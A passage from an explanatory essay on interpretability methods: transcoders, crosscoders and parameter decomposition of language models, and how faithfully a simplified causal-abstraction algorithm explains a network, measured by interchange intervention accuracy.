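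A cross-layer transcoder can represent a lasting result with one feature instead of a separate one in every layer. However, each feature's activity depends only on the layer it reads, so if a network builds up an estimate over five layers, the transcoder may represent it as one feature that is complete from the start. Crosscoders, whose features can read from several layers, should suit this case better. But *fmxcoders* (2026) found that only one or two layers effectively drive each feature of a standard crosscoder.

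A transcoder can also hide a real sequence. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested a cross-layer transcoder on a small logical model whose computation was already known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of direct connections that produced the same behavior. The researchers found that the usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this. A LessWrong post about the work adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behavior.

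This is the opposite of the error that parasite features can cause, in which a parallel computation looks sequential. It also means that the direct route from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be partly an artifact of the transcoder. The experiment with "California" didn't rule this out.

Per-layer transcoders can't skip over layers in this way, but they may still be unfaithful within a single layer. Transformer Circuits Thread discusses a layer that computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. A transcoder trained to match the layer's outputs can do so by a different mechanism. In larger models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are essentially individual neurons, but it says it is unclear whether transcoders decompose the computation faithfully.

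### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They look for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Their method relied on estimates of each component's influence. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) criticizes these estimates as often inaccurate and introduces a method that removes components at random to see which ones the network needs.

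Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple matrices and a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter at each token. To check the predictions, an optimizer searches for the most damaging way to fully or partly remove the subcomponents predicted not to matter. The decomposition has about 10,000 active subcomponents, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token.

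The check is necessary because a decomposition can fit perfectly without explaining anything. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that gives every input its own set of weights, chosen only to produce the right output for that input. It is a lookup table, much like a combined causal model with a separate region for every input. Their method excludes it by requiring that the parts needed for an input still produce the right output when any selection of the other parts is also present. Testing swaps between regions would similarly guard against lookup tables in combined causal models.

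The current decomposition meets this requirement only approximately. With only the needed subcomponents active, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. The outputs differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence after 20 rounds of searching for damaging removals, and by 40 after 320 rounds.

Subcomponents in attention layers often span several heads, so the method can find operations that studying one head at a time would miss. It is less able to find operations that span layers, because each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix. A later clustering stage can join subcomponents from different layers, but only if they matter at the same token position, so it would miss a step in which one position computes a result and another uses it. Braun and colleagues' original method recovered representations spread across layers, but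 only in toy models.

Researchers also have to choose what counts as simple, how heavily to penalize complexity, which behaviors to examine and how to describe the parts they find. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

They use the decomposition to draw their own attribution graphs, which show how strongly one part influenced another on a given input. They stress that such a graph is not an algorithm, since it doesn't show the rule that connects the parts. For example, if X + Y and Z both influence the output, the graph alone doesn't show whether the network adds or multiplies them. A researcher can use the graph to propose variables, but must still write down the rule and test it.

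### When a false algorithm is still useful

There is a good case for keeping the simple algorithms that these methods might replace, because a description can be false in its details and still explain a great deal. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which treats collisions between particles as frictionless and perfectly elastic and replaces the particles' individual energies with one temperature. Real gases don't behave exactly this way, but the law is very useful for understanding and controlling them.

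In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues treat an explanation as something that lets us predict what would happen if things were different and gives us some control over the outcome. A simplified algorithm can do both. "Add the month number, then convert the sum into a month" doesn't describe what Llama's neurons do, but it correctly predicted the results of many swaps between sums and questions about months.

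More detail isn't always an improvement. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model closes brackets and found that a graph with 14 subcomponents showed the main pathways, while the full graph was far more intricate. They argue that leaving out parts that matter only in very rare cases is usually worth the small loss of accuracy.

A precise hypothesis about an algorithm is useful even when it fails. The hypothesis that GPT-2 small first adds X and Y makes a specific prediction for every swap, so its wrong predictions in the middle layers ruled out a switch at the same layer for every input. The recall-and-extract account of chained questions is harder to refute because it allows either order.

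This defense depends on knowing how the algorithm fails. Engineers know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures. An IIA of 70% gives no such information, as two imaginary networks for the three-number sum illustrate. One mixes a tenth of the source's Z into every swap of X + Y, as in the earlier example. In the other, 32% of swaps have no effect at all and the rest work perfectly:

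| Network | IIA | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every swap is slightly off | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 32% of swaps have no effect | 0.70 | 1.5 | 18 |

The errors are differences from the predicted sum before rounding. For the network with slight mixing, the two-line algorithm is a good approximation everywhere, even though 30% of the rounded answers are wrong. For the other network, it is exactly right in most cases and can be completely wrong in the rest. The algorithm would still be useful there if the failures were confined to inputs researchers could identify beforehand, as physicists restrict the gas law to gases in equilibrium. If the failures followed no known pattern, researchers couldn't tell when to trust it.

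In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues argue that how faithful an explanation must be depends on its use, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs. For those inputs, the largest error matters more than the average error, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't measure the size of either.
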